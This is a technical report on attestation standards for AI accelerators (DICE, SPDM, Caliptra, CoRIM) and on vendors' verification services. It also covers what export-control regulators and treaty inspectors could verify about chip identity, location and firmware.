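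The paper is mostly about performance, so the omission is only weak evidence that Gaudi 3 lacks these features. Intel may document them elsewhere or describe them to customers privately. Still, the paper alone gives no reason to think that the accelerator can attest itself.

Intel has put more public effort into the host's side of the exchange than the accelerator's. Its 2026 Platform Security Report (Intel, 2026) describes TDX Connect, which lets a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor exchange data directly with an accelerator over an encrypted link. The chapter on confidential AI gives Nvidia's Blackwell as an example of a supported platform and doesn't name any Intel accelerator.

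TDX Connect requires a sixth-generation PCI Express device that supports TDISP. Gaudi 3 uses the fifth generation, so it appears not to qualify. Intel can still offer confidential AI with a competitor's GPU, because both companies follow the same standards.

### The commitments to Caliptra

In its July 2025 specification, CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. In the chip industry, an intercept is the product generation in which a planned feature first appears. The specification doesn't give product names or dates.

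Google and Microsoft both design AI accelerators, the TPU and Maia respectively. They also design general-purpose processors, so they could keep the commitment without putting Caliptra in an AI accelerator.

AMD's commitment probably refers mainly to CPUs as well. The specification then describes AMD as one of the two main suppliers of CPUs to large data centres. It also gives CPUs top priority for Caliptra, and lists accelerators and network cards as other examples. An Instinct GPU could still include Caliptra, but the commitment isn't evidence that one does.

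Caliptra's schedule is also hard to follow from public sources. Shortly after the project was announced in 2022, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. CHIPS Alliance dates the first full specification to March 2024, which left little time to finish, manufacture and install a chip that year. In October 2025, Microsoft's Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" since version 1.0, but didn't name any chips that use it.

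Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, does name a product. It has integrated Caliptra into its chip and says it has demonstrated the result with servers based on two generations of AMD's EPYC processors. The chip gets its DICE identity using a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. Axiado has also demonstrated SPDM on the chip. All of this is the company's own account, and the chip doesn't train or run large AI models.

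Someone with access to an accelerator could check for Caliptra by fetching the certificate chain over SPDM. Finding Caliptra's sequence of keys would be good evidence that the accelerator contains Caliptra or a close copy. It would be simpler to consult a list of products that have passed the trademark audit.

### Results by product

The table covers the products discussed above. "Outsider" means someone with access to the device but no private agreement with its maker.

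| Product | Standards named | Grade of evidence | Can an outsider check it from these sources? | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI350X and MI355X | DICE, no version | Marketing statement | No | May 2025 |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | DICE and SPDM, no versions | Marketing statement | No | July 2026 (DICE), undated white paper (SPDM) |
| AMD Instinct MI430X | None in the launch notice | No claim in that notice | No | July 2026 |
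| AMD Alveo MA35D (video card) | SPDM, with CoRIM | Technical documentation | Measurements and reference format documented | Undated |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | None in the technical paper | No claim in that paper | No | 2024 |
| Google's own chips, TPU not named | Caliptra | Commitment | No | July 2025 |
| Microsoft's own chips, Maia not named | Caliptra | Commitment | No | July 2025 |
| AMD server chips, Instinct not named | Caliptra | Commitment | No | July 2025 |
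| Amazon Trainium, Meta MTIA, Huawei Ascend, Intel data-centre GPUs, start-ups' accelerators | Not assessed | No grade | Not assessed | None |

The last row reflects a gap in the survey and doesn't show that these chips lack the standards. The survey may also be incomplete for Google and Microsoft, because their grade covers only the Caliptra commitment and the TPU or Maia may have other documentation. Amazon, Meta and Huawei weren't among Caliptra's four founders, but that is weak evidence that they don't use the standards, because any company can use Caliptra without having founded it, or implement DICE and SPDM without Caliptra.

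### Open Compute Project requirements

The Open Compute Project has written attestation into its designs for data-centre hardware. According to CHIPS Alliance, the project's attestation specification requires each device to have a cryptographic identity that vouches for its signed reports. In a related design, the Open Compute Project sets out what a platform must do with those reports:

1. Find out which devices are present.
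2. Collect measurements from each one.
3. Check each device's certificates back to a trusted root.
4. Check the device's signature on the measurements.
5. Accept the device or decide what to do about it.

The "platform" may be the server, its management controller or a trusted service elsewhere. The first step matters because a platform that doesn't know how many accelerators to expect can't tell when one hasn't responded. An accelerator that can't sign its measurements fails at step 4, however good its secure boot is.

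Another specification from the Open Compute Project lets data-centre operators issue their own identity certificates to devices. The operator can choose which of the device's DICE keys to certify. In Caliptra, a certificate for the owner's identity key identifies the chip but not its firmware. If the operator instead certifies a key derived from the firmware, the chip's ability to keep signing with that key shows that the measured code hasn't changed, so the operator doesn't need to compare hashes. The project calls this implicit attestation, but it requires the operator to issue a new certificate after each firmware update.

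The programme for the project's October 2026 summit included a talk by speakers from Google and AMD on provisioning device identities over SPDM. The CHIPS Alliance listing for the talk mentions the needs of both data-centre operators and their tenants. If tenants could install their own identities, they would depend less on the operator's list of known chips.

The Open Compute Project can't force anyone to follow its specifications. They become binding when a buyer puts them in a contract.

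### Purchasing terms

According to SemiAnalysis, Caliptra grew out of such demands. Microsoft and Google each wanted their own root of trust in the chips they designed and bought, and AMD, which sells to both, wanted them to agree on one. Based on conversations with engineers at the 2022 summit, SemiAnalysis concluded that both companies would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller supplied to their data centres.

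That would be a strong incentive, as few makers of data-centre chips can afford to lose two customers of that size. But the
claim is a second-hand forecast from 2022, and it doesn't establish what the companies' contracts require now or whether they have made exceptions for accelerators in short supply.

Such terms could also benefit smaller buyers. Designing a separate chip for each customer is expensive, so a root of trust added for Microsoft would probably be in the chips everyone else buys. Smaller buyers may not get the same documentation, however. A large cloud provider can obtain certificates and reference values under a confidentiality agreement, while a university with the same GPU has only the marketing material. An accelerator can therefore implement both standards fully and still get a poor grade in the table.

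### Confidential-computing customers

The third source of pressure is customers who want to hide their data from the cloud provider. The Open Compute Project notes that servers have traditionally relied on a separate root of trust on the motherboard to make up for differences between chips. It argues that confidential computing requires each chip to prove its own trustworthiness.

AMD's and Intel's latest systems build that requirement into the procedure. According to an AMD white paper, with SEV-TIO, AMD's counterpart to TDX Connect, the protected virtual machine retrieves the device's identity and configuration before letting the device read the machine's memory. An accelerator that can't provide this information stays outside the protected area, and its data must pass through a shared buffer, which is slower.

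The Linux kernel is gaining common software for this. Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM*, a set of patches from November 2025, begins to add SEV-TIO on top of code that developers are writing together for Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors. They plan to add the functions in phases:

1. The host encrypts the PCI Express link.
2. The virtual machine receives a report on the device, whose configuration is locked, and decides whether to accept it.
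3. The virtual machine and the device get direct access to each other's protected memory.

The common code should give accelerator makers more reason to implement TDISP, because one implementation could work with several kinds of host. Commercial use is just starting, though. In Intel's 2026 report, Microsoft's Vikas Bhatia says the work to bring TDX Connect to Azure's confidential virtual machines is in "early development".

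This pressure encourages adoption of SPDM more than DICE. TDISP needs an SPDM session, which a device can open with a single fixed key set at the factory. Buyers who want keys that change with the firmware have to ask for DICE or Caliptra separately.

### Clouds that rent out their own chips

A company that sells accelerators has to convince buyers who install them in their own buildings to trust the hardware. Google rents out its TPUs through its own cloud, as Amazon does with Trainium, so each company is the main buyer of its own chip. Its staff can read the measurements, compare them with internal reference values and replace a faulty board without publishing anything.

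Publication would also require the cloud provider to maintain reference files for every firmware release, explain failures to customers and reveal how often it updates its machines. Competitors could learn about the design from the list of measurements. A customer who rents a chip by the hour has little power to demand publication unless many others want it too.

The evidence would also prove less than it does for a chip from an independent maker. Suppose a hospital rents an Nvidia GPU from a cloud company it doesn't fully trust. Nvidia certifies the GPU's key, so the cloud company can't forge the evidence without Nvidia's help or a flaw in the GPU. If the cloud company designed the accelerator, it would certify the key itself and could forge the evidence without anyone's help.

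Published evidence would still protect the hospital against threats such as an intruder or a single dishonest technician who controls a server but not the company's certificate authority. To protect the hospital against the company itself, someone independent would have to audit the factory, the certificate authority and the firmware. Caliptra makes part of that audit easier because its design is public, which may be one reason two cloud companies with their own chips helped found it.

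### How much of the installed base is covered?

This evidence isn't enough to reliably estimate the percentage of AI accelerators in use that implement the standards. The makers say which models implement them, but calculating a share would also require the number of working units of each model. AMD's claim that eight of the ten largest AI organisations use Instinct GPUs doesn't help, because it counts customers rather than GPUs and includes older generations. CHIPS Alliance expects millions of chips with Caliptra, but its forecast covers every kind of device, including drives.

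Even if every claim in the brochure is correct, most Instinct GPUs now in use belong to generations before the MI455X. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), AMD planned the first Helios shipments for the end of the third quarter of 2026, with volumes growing into 2027.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about what chips can do or what their owners can check today. An H100 in ordinary mode has the necessary hardware, but Nvidia's attestation tools for that generation work only in confidential-computing mode, so it would count only in the first sense. An MI355X might also count in the first sense, based on AMD's datasheet, but an owner couldn't verify any measurements with the datasheet alone.

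The share of accelerators with some form of attestation is probably rising, since Nvidia and AMD both advertise it for their newest GPUs and data centres gradually retire older ones. The largest uncertainty is the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Outsiders don't have exact numbers for these chips, and the commitments to use Caliptra don't show which of them, if any, already contain it.

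## Do open standards reduce dependence on vendors' attestation services?

Open standards let customers check a chip without using the maker's verification service, but customers still rely on the maker's signatures. For example, an Nvidia customer can run a verifier on its own server, but the verifier compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia signs and traces the GPU's identity to a certificate that Nvidia issued. The table divides this dependence into seven parts.

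| What the customer depends on | What open standards and code change | What stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | SPDM defines common requests and replies | Meaning of the measurements, and often the software that reaches the device |
| Verifying software | Anyone can write or run a verifier | Documentation that programmers need |
| Root certificate | Owners can certify devices under their own root after delivery | Proof that a new device is genuine |
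| Revocation answers | OCSP has a public format, and customers can store answers | The decision to revoke, and the signature on the answer |
| Reference values | CoRIM provides a common format, and any server can hold copies | The values and the signature on them |
| Knowledge of what the firmware does | Anyone can read open code, and outside firms can review closed code | Access to closed code |
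| The factory | DICE allows designs in which the complete secret never leaves the chip | Making the chip and certifying its first key |

### Nvidia's three services

Nvidia runs three cloud services for attestation. One of them, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), is a verifier. A customer's software sends it evidence from a GPU, and NRAS returns a signed token with the result of each check and an overall verdict of true or false.

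The RIM Service stores Nvidia's manifests. Contributors to the IETF wiki queried it in April 2025 with ordinary web requests. One request returns a list of identifiers, such as "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05" for a Hopper driver, and another returns the manifest for a given identifier. The OCSP service reports whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate.

Nvidia says central storage improves security because it keeps reference values away from customer networks that an intruder may control. But Nvidia signs every manifest, so an intruder can't alter a local copy without invalidating the signature. Deleting the copy would only make attestation fail.

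Nvidia learns about its customers from these services. According to its privacy notice, it collects IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs. Customers who run their own verifier still reveal some of this information, because an OCSP request contains a certificate's serial number. From the request, Nvidia could work out which GPU a customer is checking and when.

### What a local verifier replaces

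Nvidia also supplies a verifier that customers can run themselves. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that collects the evidence and compares the values on the customer's machine, but gets manifests and revocation status from Nvidia's cloud.

This removes NRAS from the process, so the customer no longer has to trust a remote server to report the result correctly. A false "pass" from NRAS, caused by a bug or an intrusion, would have no effect. The customer can also read the code that produces the result.

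Customers can also store Nvidia's files on their own servers. In February 2025, Nvidia let users change the addresses from which the verifier gets manifests and revocation responses. Manifests are easy to store this way because their signatures stay valid wherever the files are kept.

Revocation responses are harder to store because a stored response fails the verifier's nonce check. The February 2025 release therefore also lets users turn off that check, but doing so removes the protection against replayed responses.

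### What an offline site must still obtain

A site without an internet connection can attest its GPUs if someone regularly brings in the necessary files:

- Nvidia's root certificate
- the manifests for every driver and VBIOS release in use
- recent revocation answers for the certificates of the GPUs and manifests
- security bulletins, which show whether a release has known flaws

Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for such sites called Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. A site could build its own store from the public services, but it would have to decide how long to keep each file, since the RIM Service doesn't specify this.

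Expiry dates also limit how long a site can go without new files. In a sample token from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate never expires, but the certificates for its VBIOS and driver manifests expire in October and December 2027. If the site changed nothing, its GPUs would start to fail a strict check that October.

Nvidia chooses these dates and could choose later ones. The IETF contributors found that the certificate for ConnectX-7 manifests is valid until the end of 2039. The certificate also includes the address of a revocation list, a signed file of all the certificates an authority has revoked. An offline site can import one such file more easily than a separate status response for each certificate.

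### A second company's verifier

Intel Trust Authority is an example of a second company doing the verification. It attests protected virtual machines on Intel processors and can include up to eight Nvidia GPUs in the same request.

By default, Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, NRAS. Intel then checks the certificate on NRAS's token and copies the GPU results into its own token. Intel's sample token still lists NRAS as the issuer of the GPU results.

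If NRAS is unavailable, Intel doesn't return a token, even though it can check the processor without Nvidia's help. A long delay can also make the nonce expire before the check finishes. Intel strongly recommends using an NRAS access key in production, because without one Nvidia doesn't guarantee that NRAS will be available and may limit the number of requests.

The customer gets the convenience of one token and one place to set policy for both chips, but no second check of the GPU. Intel describes the two services as independent verifiers, and they are independent of each other, but each belongs to the maker of the chip it checks.

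Intel also offers an optional local GPU verifier, which replaces the call to NRAS but still gets its manifests and certificate status from Nvidia. With this option, a second company carries out the comparison, but Nvidia still supplies the values that the GPU must match.

### Open-source verifiers

Other open-source projects replace different parts of the process. The inference company Confident Security has published a library that collects evidence from Nvidia's GPUs and NVLink switches. According to *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*, the library uses NRAS for verification. It reaches the devices through Nvidia's management libraries, and Intel's software reaches GPUs the same way. SPDM makes the evidence format public, but in practice these programs need the vendor's software to collect the evidence.

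Project Veraison develops open-source software for verifiers that handle devices from different makers. Nvidia uses Veraison's libraries to create CoRIM files for network chips, so Nvidia and an independent verifier can share code. But Nvidia's files follow an older draft of CoRIM, and as of July 2025 users had to install a compatibility version of Veraison's command-line tool to work with these files.

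A common file format also doesn't guarantee that a general-purpose verifier can find the right entry. The IETF contributors considered how to connect Nvidia's RIM Service to CoSERV, a proposed common format for requesting reference values. The entries in the ConnectX-7 file don't identify the product, so the connecting software would need Nvidia-specific code to construct an identifier from other information, and someone would have to maintain that code.

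Management controllers can use open software too. In *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing* (April 2026), Microsoft's Gary Beihl reported tests of OpenBMC with an emulated SPDM device. OpenBMC found the device, checked its certificates, sent it a challenge and published the result over Redfish. The 14 test scenarios included a device with the wrong key, which OpenBMC rejected. These steps establish a device's identity, but checking its firmware would also require reference values from the maker.

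Linux developers have debated whether the operating system should check devices itself. In a February 2026 exchange quoted by Williams (2026), Jason Gunthorpe argued that in confidential computing "the verifier needs to be external". Lukas Wunner replied that some products support device authentication but not TDISP, and that his modest goal was to let Linux authenticate them. Wunner's approach suits a company that controls its own server, but a remote customer can't rely on the operating system's check of a card without first attesting the operating system.

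### Intel's plan for a shared root

If every chip maker has its own root certificate, each verifier has to collect those roots and decide which to trust. *Platform Security Services Overview*, by Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, describes Intel's 2023 proposal for a shared root authority run by an Intel subsidiary. It would certify each chip maker's authority, which would then certify that maker's devices.

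Intel also planned to host CoRIM files, answer revocation queries and run an attestation service for devices from many makers. Customers would set their own policies. Small manufacturers would benefit most, because running a secure certificate authority is expensive and requires specialist staff.

A shared root would replace a long list of trusted roots with one, but the makers' statements would be no more independent, because each maker would still certify its own chips and supply its own reference values. Customers would also have to trust Intel, which competes with many of those makers. An attacker who stole the shared root's key could impersonate devices from every participating company, while the theft of one maker's key normally affects only that maker's devices.

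Nvidia's verifier still requires a GPU's certificates to belong to Nvidia's certificate authority, according to Nvidia's list of GPU claims. The plan is therefore evidence that Intel recognised the problem, but not that the industry adopted Intel's solution.

### Certificates from the owner

The Open Compute Project takes a different approach in *Device Identity Provisioning*, its draft specification for certificates issued by owners and tenants. Engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia contributed to it.

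An operator with devices from ten makers could then use one root for its everyday checks. This also limits the damage if an attacker steals a maker's certificate authority key. The attacker could create valid certificates for fake GPUs, and a verifier that trusted the maker's root would accept them. An operator that had certified its GPUs before the theft could keep using them and reject any others. The Open Compute Project calls this arrangement "point-in-time" trust, because the operator relies on the maker's certificates only when it enrols a device.

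But the owner's certificate authority also becomes a target for attackers. If a maker revokes a GPU's certificate because someone has extracted its key, a verifier that checks only the owner's certificate won't detect the revocation. The specification doesn't cover revocation, so owners have to keep querying the maker's service or maintain their own list of revoked certificates.

#### Why an ordinary certificate request isn't enough

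SPDM's `GET_CSR` command asks a device for a certificate signing request, which the device signs with the private key of the new key pair. The signature proves that somebody holds that private key, but not that the key is inside the device. An attacker between the owner and the device could substitute a request signed with a key on a laptop, and the owner might certify that key.

An attested certificate request adds a signature from a key that the owner can already link to the device. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* explains how this works with Caliptra:

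1. The owner attests the chip through slot 0, which contains the vendor's certificates.
2. The owner asks for a request for the LDevID key, the local identity described earlier, and sends a nonce.
3. Caliptra's runtime firmware puts the request and the nonce in a signed message. It signs with the runtime alias key.
4. The owner checks the message and issues a certificate for the LDevID key.
5. The owner writes the certificate to slot 2. From then on, it can attest the chip through that slot.

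The signature in step 3 ties the new key to the chip's measured state, because the runtime alias key depends on the firmware. The owner can therefore use a valid signature to identify which chip sent the request and which firmware it was running. The message also lists the kinds of input that go into the new key, such as the owner's fuses or the first code, so the owner can predict which updates will change the key.

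Some devices can't sign a request with certain keys, including the LDevID key. The specification lets them fill that signature with zeros, because the outer signature still shows where the request came from.

A tenant can enrol the same chip in slot 3 by default. Enrolment has to happen in a working data centre, so Caliptra requires authorisation before anyone can write to a slot. Otherwise an attacker could install false certificates, or wear out the chip's memory by writing to it repeatedly. CHIPS Alliance decided against locking the slots permanently in a secure facility, because the next owner of the hardware would need a way to unlock them.

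#### Vendor-defined messages and SPDM 1.5

SPDM has no standard message for an attested request, but it lets companies and standards bodies define their own messages. These are called "vendor-defined" even when no chip vendor wrote them. The Open Compute Project's messages carry its registered number, 42623, so a device can recognise them. Early adopters can use attested requests now, but only if both sides have added code to support these messages. The formal proofs by Cremers and colleagues don't cover such additions.

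The format was still changing in mid-2026. Damato (2026), in *device-identity-provisioning*, proposed a signed list of all the device's identity keys, so that an owner could see the choices before requesting a certificate. The outer signature was optional in the earlier draft, but Damato made it compulsory after a review. A reviewer also suggested that Caliptra should define its own labels for the inputs to its keys. If every maker did that, verifiers would again need separate code for each maker.

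In August 2026 CHIPS Alliance wrote that the Open Compute Project was working to add the feature to SPDM itself, and that it expected this in version 1.5. That would give all makers one standard method, but it wouldn't help every existing device. Caliptra's method already needs SPDM 1.3 or later, while Nvidia lists version 1.1 for its network chips.

### Outside reviews of firmware

A matching reference value shows that a chip runs the vendor's release, but not whether the release is secure. The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which began in 2023, lets outside companies examine closed firmware and report on it.

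Large cloud providers already commissioned such audits but usually kept the results private. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, says that S.A.F.E. makes short reports public. AMD was among the first to prototype one, for its Instinct MI300X GPUs. Caliptra's circuit design, ROM and firmware have also gone through a S.A.F.E. audit, according to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025).

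Three employees of NCC Group, which performs these reviews, explain the process. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Flaws that could compromise one component, often by reading its source code |
| Scope 2 | How components interact and which of them trust each other |
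| Scope 3 | Resistance to physical attacks, such as electrical glitches |

Reviewers get internal documents and access to the vendor's engineers. In one recent test, NCC Group tried to bypass a chip's secure boot with electrical or similar disturbances and soon found that such attacks were plausible. An outsider who saw only the chip's measurements could not have discovered this.

The vendor keeps considerable control, however. It chooses the reviewer from an Open Compute Project list and decides whether to publish the short report. It must publish the report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, but if it dislikes the findings, it can give up the endorsement and keep the report private. S.A.F.E. also has no pass mark, so a published report may list unsolved problems. Because the endorsement applies to one firmware release on one product, the reviewer has to examine the changes before endorsing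 the next release.

A companion document, S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), published in January 2026, gives reviewers requirements to check against. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's review service, S.O.L.I.D. requires firmware to be protected against downgrades and to provide its measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later. Seven months after S.O.L.I.D. was published, CHIPS Alliance still described SPDM 1.5 as a future version, so the SPDM requirement is more a goal for new designs than a test today's accelerators can pass.

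Bryankel argues that S.A.F.E., combined with attestation, "removes trust in a single entity". This fairly describes the firmware review, since a vendor hiding a flaw would have to deceive the reviewer or collude with it, but it overstates the case for the whole system. The reviewer examines a product and its code, while only the vendor certifies each chip that leaves the factory.

### Public logs of firmware releases

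A vendor could also give most customers the firmware that reviewers saw and send one customer a different version. Both versions could have valid signatures and matching manifests. A public log would make this harder to hide.

The log would contain the hash of every release, and nobody could remove or change an entry without others noticing. If a verifier accepted only firmware whose hash was in the log, the vendor would have to publish the hash of the special version too. Customers and researchers could then ask why it existed.

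Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense planned to present such a log at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit. According to CHIPS Alliance, it would list the individual software packages inside a management controller's firmware instead of only the complete image. An owner could see which package changed after an update.

The design combines the packages' hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, remains. To show that a package is in the tree, the vendor supplies only the hashes needed to recalculate the root from that package, which is ten hashes for an image with 1,024 packages.

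The proposal covers management controllers but not the closed firmware inside accelerators. A GPU maker could log the hash of a complete closed firmware image without revealing its code. Customers could then confirm that they all received the same release, but they would still need a reviewer to find out what it does.

### The case for lower switching costs

A buyer that switches accelerator makers can keep much of its verification software if both makers follow the standards, including most of the code for sending SPDM requests, checking signatures and reading CoRIM files. The buyer would need new reference values, a new explanation of what the measurements mean and perhaps a new driver library. If it issues its own certificates for the devices, it could also keep its root certificate for everyday checks.

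With a private protocol, the buyer would have to replace all of this or pay the new maker to support its system. A cloud provider with several kinds of accelerator would have to do the same work for each one. Standards also let a new verification company compete without first persuading every chip maker to reveal its message format.

Public specifications have already allowed useful independent work. Cremers and colleagues found a serious flaw in SPDM, and the IETF contributors found an undocumented field in a ConnectX-7 reference file. Neither group needed to work for a chip maker to do this. If a vendor's own verifier wrongly accepted a GPU, an independent one could catch the error by checking the same evidence.

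Open standards reduce dependence on the vendor less for Nvidia's GPUs than they would for an ideal device. In April 2025, Nvidia's RIM Service provided CoRIM files only for ConnectX-7 and used SWID for everything else. Nvidia's list of measured items also includes "signed opaque data", proprietary structures that an outside verifier can compare but not interpret.

### The same company still vouches for its chip

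The opposing argument is that open standards don't protect customers from a dishonest vendor, or from an attacker who has stolen a vendor's signing keys. Someone with Nvidia's keys could put a back door in the firmware of one customer's GPUs, then sign the altered firmware and a manifest that lists its hash. The GPUs would measure the firmware correctly, and SPDM would deliver the measurements intact. Nvidia's local verifier, Intel's verifier and one written by the customer would all report a match.

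The attacker could also certify a key held outside any chip, the fraud described earlier for Caliptra, and use it to simulate a GPU. A second verifier wouldn't help, because it would rely on the same false certificate. An owner's certificate would help only if the owner had enrolled a genuine GPU first.

Open firmware projects have the same limit. OpenPRoT, an open design for the firmware of a server's root of trust, covers a local verifier, CoRIM and certificates from the owner. Each vendor is still responsible for the boot ROM and the secrets that go into the hardware, and a remote customer can't check either.

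Even an honest vendor's control over revocation matters, because a court or government could order the vendor to revoke a customer's certificates or stop supplying manifests for new firmware. The GPUs would still work, but a verifier that followed the vendor's answers would reject them. The customer could override the result, but might then also ignore a revocation made for security reasons.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different threats. Standards and local verification protect well against an NRAS outage, a mistake in Nvidia's verifier, and being tied to one maker's protocol. A buyer who distrusts the maker itself needs independent checks of its factory, certificate authority and firmware, of which S.A.F.E. covers only the firmware.

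## What could a regulator or inspector check with these standards?

A signed SPDM report, from a device that supports the optional messages, can tell a regulator two things. A key certified by a particular maker answered a question just now, and the chip holding it measured certain firmware when it started. The report doesn't give the chip's location, the jobs it runs or the people who run them. It also can't reveal chips that nobody declared. Export-control officials and treaty inspectors need much of that missing information, so they would have to combine the report with other evidence:

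| Task | What the signed report contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a registered chip is still at its declared site | The chip's identity, and proof that its key still works | A timed exchange or a visit |
| Confirm that a chip runs approved firmware | Measurements from the last start | Reference values, a list of approved releases and repeated checks |
| Check hardware declared under an agreement between states | Identity and firmware of each chip that inspectors reach | Production and sales records, and searches for undeclared sites |

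### Is a registered chip still where its owner says?

A regulator first needs a register that links each chip's identity certificate to a buyer and a site. The regulator can then send the chip a nonce and check the signature on its response. But the signature doesn't show where the chip is, so a chip would pass this check in Shenzhen as well as in Singapore.

Timing can narrow down a chip's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip between question and answer allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, which rules out mainland China. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Dorsey (2026) reports in a Heritage Foundation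 commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, that this kind of check has been demonstrated with Nvidia H100s.

SPDM wasn't designed for measuring distance. A device normally has up to 100 milliseconds to send a simple reply, enough time for a signal to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. Signing also takes time, and the 3.5 milliseconds that Alves and colleagues measured for a challenge would add 350 kilometres to the possible distance unless the regulator knew the delay and subtracted it. The program that relays the messages adds more delay. The result may be precise enough to identify the device's country in some regions, but not its building.

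Timing also locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left it. Research in 2025 showed that evidence from a genuine device can be presented on behalf of another machine. A verifier can prevent this by requiring evidence that ties the device to that machine, such as a session key that appears in both signed reports.

A missing response is harder to interpret than a late one, because the chip may be broken, switched off, in storage as a spare or in another country. A regulator would need a rule for how long a chip can go without responding before its owner has to show it to an inspector.

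### Does it run approved firmware?

The standards are best suited to checking whether chips run approved firmware. The regulator lists the firmware releases it accepts, perhaps because they fix a known flaw, and compares each chip's measurements with the reference values for those releases. It can also require debugging to be off.

A single check covers only one moment. If checks happen at noon every day, an owner could run other firmware for most of the day and restart with the approved release before noon. Checks at random times work better, especially if the deadline for answering is shorter than a restart takes, because the owner then can't change the firmware after the request arrives. But a short deadline would also produce false alarms whenever a network connection failed. Measurements taken at startup also can't reveal changes an intruder makes to the firmware after boot.

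Approved firmware can run both permitted and forbidden jobs. A GPU uses the same firmware to train a large language model as to simulate the weather, so its attestation report looks the same in both cases. To learn about the jobs, a regulator would need firmware that records them and a way to know that the record was accurate. Attestation could then show that the recording firmware had started, and SPDM's event logs might carry the record. A device can support SPDM without doing any of this.

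The report also does not identify the customer. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to advanced chips. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the rules are meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A GPU in Malaysia could pass every check of its identity, location and firmware while a company covered by those restrictions rented it over the internet. The regulator would have to find that out from the cloud provider's customer records.

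### Checking a declaration between states

Suppose two states agree to declare their AI accelerators, and one declares 10,000 chips in a data centre. Inspectors can test a sample by choosing certificates at random from the declaration, asking the host to point out the matching boards and challenging each one. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

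Sampling from a list of declared chips can't find chips left off the list. SPDM can't search for hidden devices either, because a chip answers only a requester that already has a connection to it. Inspectors could use the maker's records of device certificates issued to estimate how many chips it has made, then subtract the number declared and ask what happened to the rest.

Some chips that don't produce a signature will have been scrapped, but attestation can't confirm this, because a working chip that is switched off can't sign anything either. Revoking a chip's certificate doesn't prove that the chip was destroyed, because a working chip could still train models without a valid certificate.

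### What a common standard would add

With SPDM, an inspector could use one program to query chips from several makers. If each maker used a private protocol, the inspector would need a separate tool for each one, and the host would have to examine every tool before allowing it near its servers. The inspector and the host could both read the source code of a common library such as libspdm and compile it themselves.

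The host could run the program and give the inspectors the signed transcript, so the inspectors might not need to connect anything. This would suit a host that fears espionage, but the inspectors would lose the assurance that comes from querying a board they can see.

A third party can also use a transcript as evidence and check its signature without contacting the maker's server. But only the person who generated the nonce knows for certain that it was new, so the third party can't be certain that the transcript is recent. Two states could solve this by each supplying half of SPDM's 32-byte nonce. Each state would then know that the chip had signed after receiving that state's half.

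Inspectors would still have to bring each maker's root certificate, reference values and documentation with them, along with recent revocation data.

### When the maker is in a rival state

Export controls are the easier case. When US officials check an Nvidia GPU in Malaysia, Nvidia is under US jurisdiction, and the officials have little reason to suspect it of forging certificates for a smuggler.

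Under an agreement between rival countries, inspectors could have to trust a maker based in the country they are inspecting. If US inspectors visited a Chinese data centre with Chinese accelerators, the root certificate and the reference values would come from a company that the Chinese government might be able to command. If the company issued false certificates, a computer at the declared site could respond to the inspectors' checks in place of accelerators that were somewhere else. Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia GPUs in the United States would face the same problem.

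A state that owns a rival's chips worries instead that the maker could use the firmware to spy on it or disable the chips. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia says its tracking service has no "kill switch", but a foreign government can't confirm that from a firmware hash.

If a chip accepts the inspectors' certificate, they could enroll it on their first visit, as an owner can, and so depend less on the maker. Any certificates the maker forged later would then be useless. If the chip has Caliptra, both states could also watch it add field entropy.

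These checks would not detect a chip built to leak its keys. To find one, inspectors would have to take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. They would also want to build the firmware from source, which closed firmware such as the H100's doesn't allow.

### The Chip Security Act

The leading US proposal for locating chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

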